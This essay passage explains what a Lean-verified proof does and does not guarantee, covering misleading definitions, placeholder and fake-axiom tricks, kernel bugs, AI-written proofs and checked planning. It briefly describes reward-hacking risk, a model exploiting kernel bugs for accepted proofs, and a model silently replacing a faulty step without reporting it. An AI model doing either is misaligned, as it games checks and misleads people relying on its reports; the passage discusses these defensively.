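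A reader who knows Lean could spot either mistake by reading a line or two, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The definitions behind its statement take up about 5,600 lines, and according to a Xena Project post, nobody its author had met claimed to have checked all the important ones. The post calls the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable, since a mistake in a definition would often make such a precise theorem false, but this evidence is weaker than the guarantee for the proof itself.

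Nobody has a reliable general rate for these errors. According to the post, the Lean code for about 38 of 290 OpenAI results (13%) doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, so these are gaps in coverage rather than mistranslations. Still, a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could be misled about what had been checked.

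On a much smaller scale, Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a little-known website's audit of its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site were stronger than what the files proved.

### Extra axioms, unfinished steps and bugs

Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, for a step that the author hasn't written yet. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, calls it a universal proof because it completes any proof. An author can also add an axiom. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), a Lean user proved that 2 + 2 = 5 by adding a false axiom named like the standard axiom `propext`, but with a Greek omicron in place of the letter o. A reader could easily miss the difference, but a program comparing the names would catch it.

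Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, wrote six misleading files that all appear to compile successfully, along with an honest one for comparison:

| Trick | Files | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading definitions or types | 3 | Reading the statement and its definitions |
| An extra axiom or a placeholder | 2 | Listing the axioms behind the theorem |
| Skipping the kernel check | 1 | Running the finished proof through the kernel again |

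Software can deal with the last two rows. The official Lean manual puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones and recommends a tool called comparator for checking them. A person supplies the statement and a list of permitted axioms, and the tool checks that the model's file proves that statement from those axioms alone. This prevents the model from changing the statement, but the person can still write the statement incorrectly.

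Kernels also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about repeatedly halving or tripling whole numbers. The kernel accepted it because it failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. De Moura writes that the developers produced a fix an hour after another user reported the bug. A week-old version of a second kernel, nanoda, had also accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug. Such bugs are a particular risk with AI, since a model rewarded for every accepted proof is also rewarded for exploiting a bug.

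Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so a false proof would have to get past all of them. But they aren't fully independent. One, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had carried over that part of the design.

Errors can also come from the software around a kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as checked because of a fault in how it extracts pieces of text, not in the kernel's logic. Checking a proof again with different software should make such an error much less likely to go unnoticed.

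### The words around the proof

People usually read about a theorem in ordinary language, which the kernel doesn't check. As Aaronson explains, the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which its authors had never expected to exist. It doesn't affect the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers. Yet after the proof was announced, a computer scientist told 137,000 followers on social media that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". A chatbot could make the same mistake when explaining a theorem it had just proved correctly.

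The guarantee doesn't cover the written proof either. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its model first found the arguments for ten results in August 2026, and people then wrote them up with its help. The model translated them into Lean only afterwards, so each result has two proofs, which can differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with another OpenAI result, on equations for fluid flow. A model whose translation has to pass Lean's check can replace a faulty step from the written proof with a different one that works, without reporting the change.

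Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result is a good reason not to treat a Lean check as certifying a whole paper. The result matters less for the theorem itself, because a mathematician only has to compare one formal statement with its intended meaning. If they match, the Lean proof establishes the theorem even if the written proof is wrong.

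A correct proof can also do little to help its readers understand the result. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that one OpenAI paper explains routine preliminaries at length but buries the key idea, and that the Lean proof gives no understanding.

### Programs and plans

Lean can also check proofs about computer programs, including one of the new kernels, con-leche. Claude wrote con-leche and a proof that it never accepts a contradiction if the underlying set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof. The proof doesn't cover the compiler, which turns the program into instructions for a computer, so the developers made a second version in another programming language and proved that it follows the same checking procedure.

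Someone has to state what the program should do, just as someone has to state the theorem in mathematics. If the only requirement for a sorting program is that its output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The developer must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

A separate program can also check plans. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system in which a language model suggests plans and other programs test them. In one experiment, the model had to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. A program called VAL checked each plan against formal rules for moving blocks, one of which is that a block must have nothing on top of it before it can be lifted. If a move broke a rule, the model received the error and tried again.

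Within 15 rounds, the system solved 82% of the block problems and 70% of a set of delivery problems. When the researchers disguised the block problems by renaming the objects and actions, it solved only about 10%. The checker was equally strict in all three cases and passed only plans that worked under the rules, so these figures measure how often the model found a workable plan.

These rules have the same role as Lean's axioms. If the description of a delivery network omits a bridge closure, the checker will accept a route across that bridge. Kambhampati and colleagues also allow critics that judge a plan's style or whether it suits the user's preferences. Language models can serve as these critics, but their approval has no guarantee comparable to the checker's.

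### Why a birthday has no kernel

Lean's kernel could check the inference that gives Mia Holdner's birthday from her cousin's, but it could not tell whether the cousin's date is a misprint. There is also no agreed list of axioms about people, laws or medicines. Such a list would need updating, because a court can overrule a decision and a shop can change its opening hours, whereas a theorem remains true. Many everyday terms also lack exact definitions. A kernel could check whether a building is "suitable for children" only after someone had defined the phrase precisely, and people would disagree about the definition.

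Most everyday questions are also about premises rather than their consequences. Someone who wants to know when Mia Holdner was born usually needs a reliable record of the date, which proof checking cannot supply.
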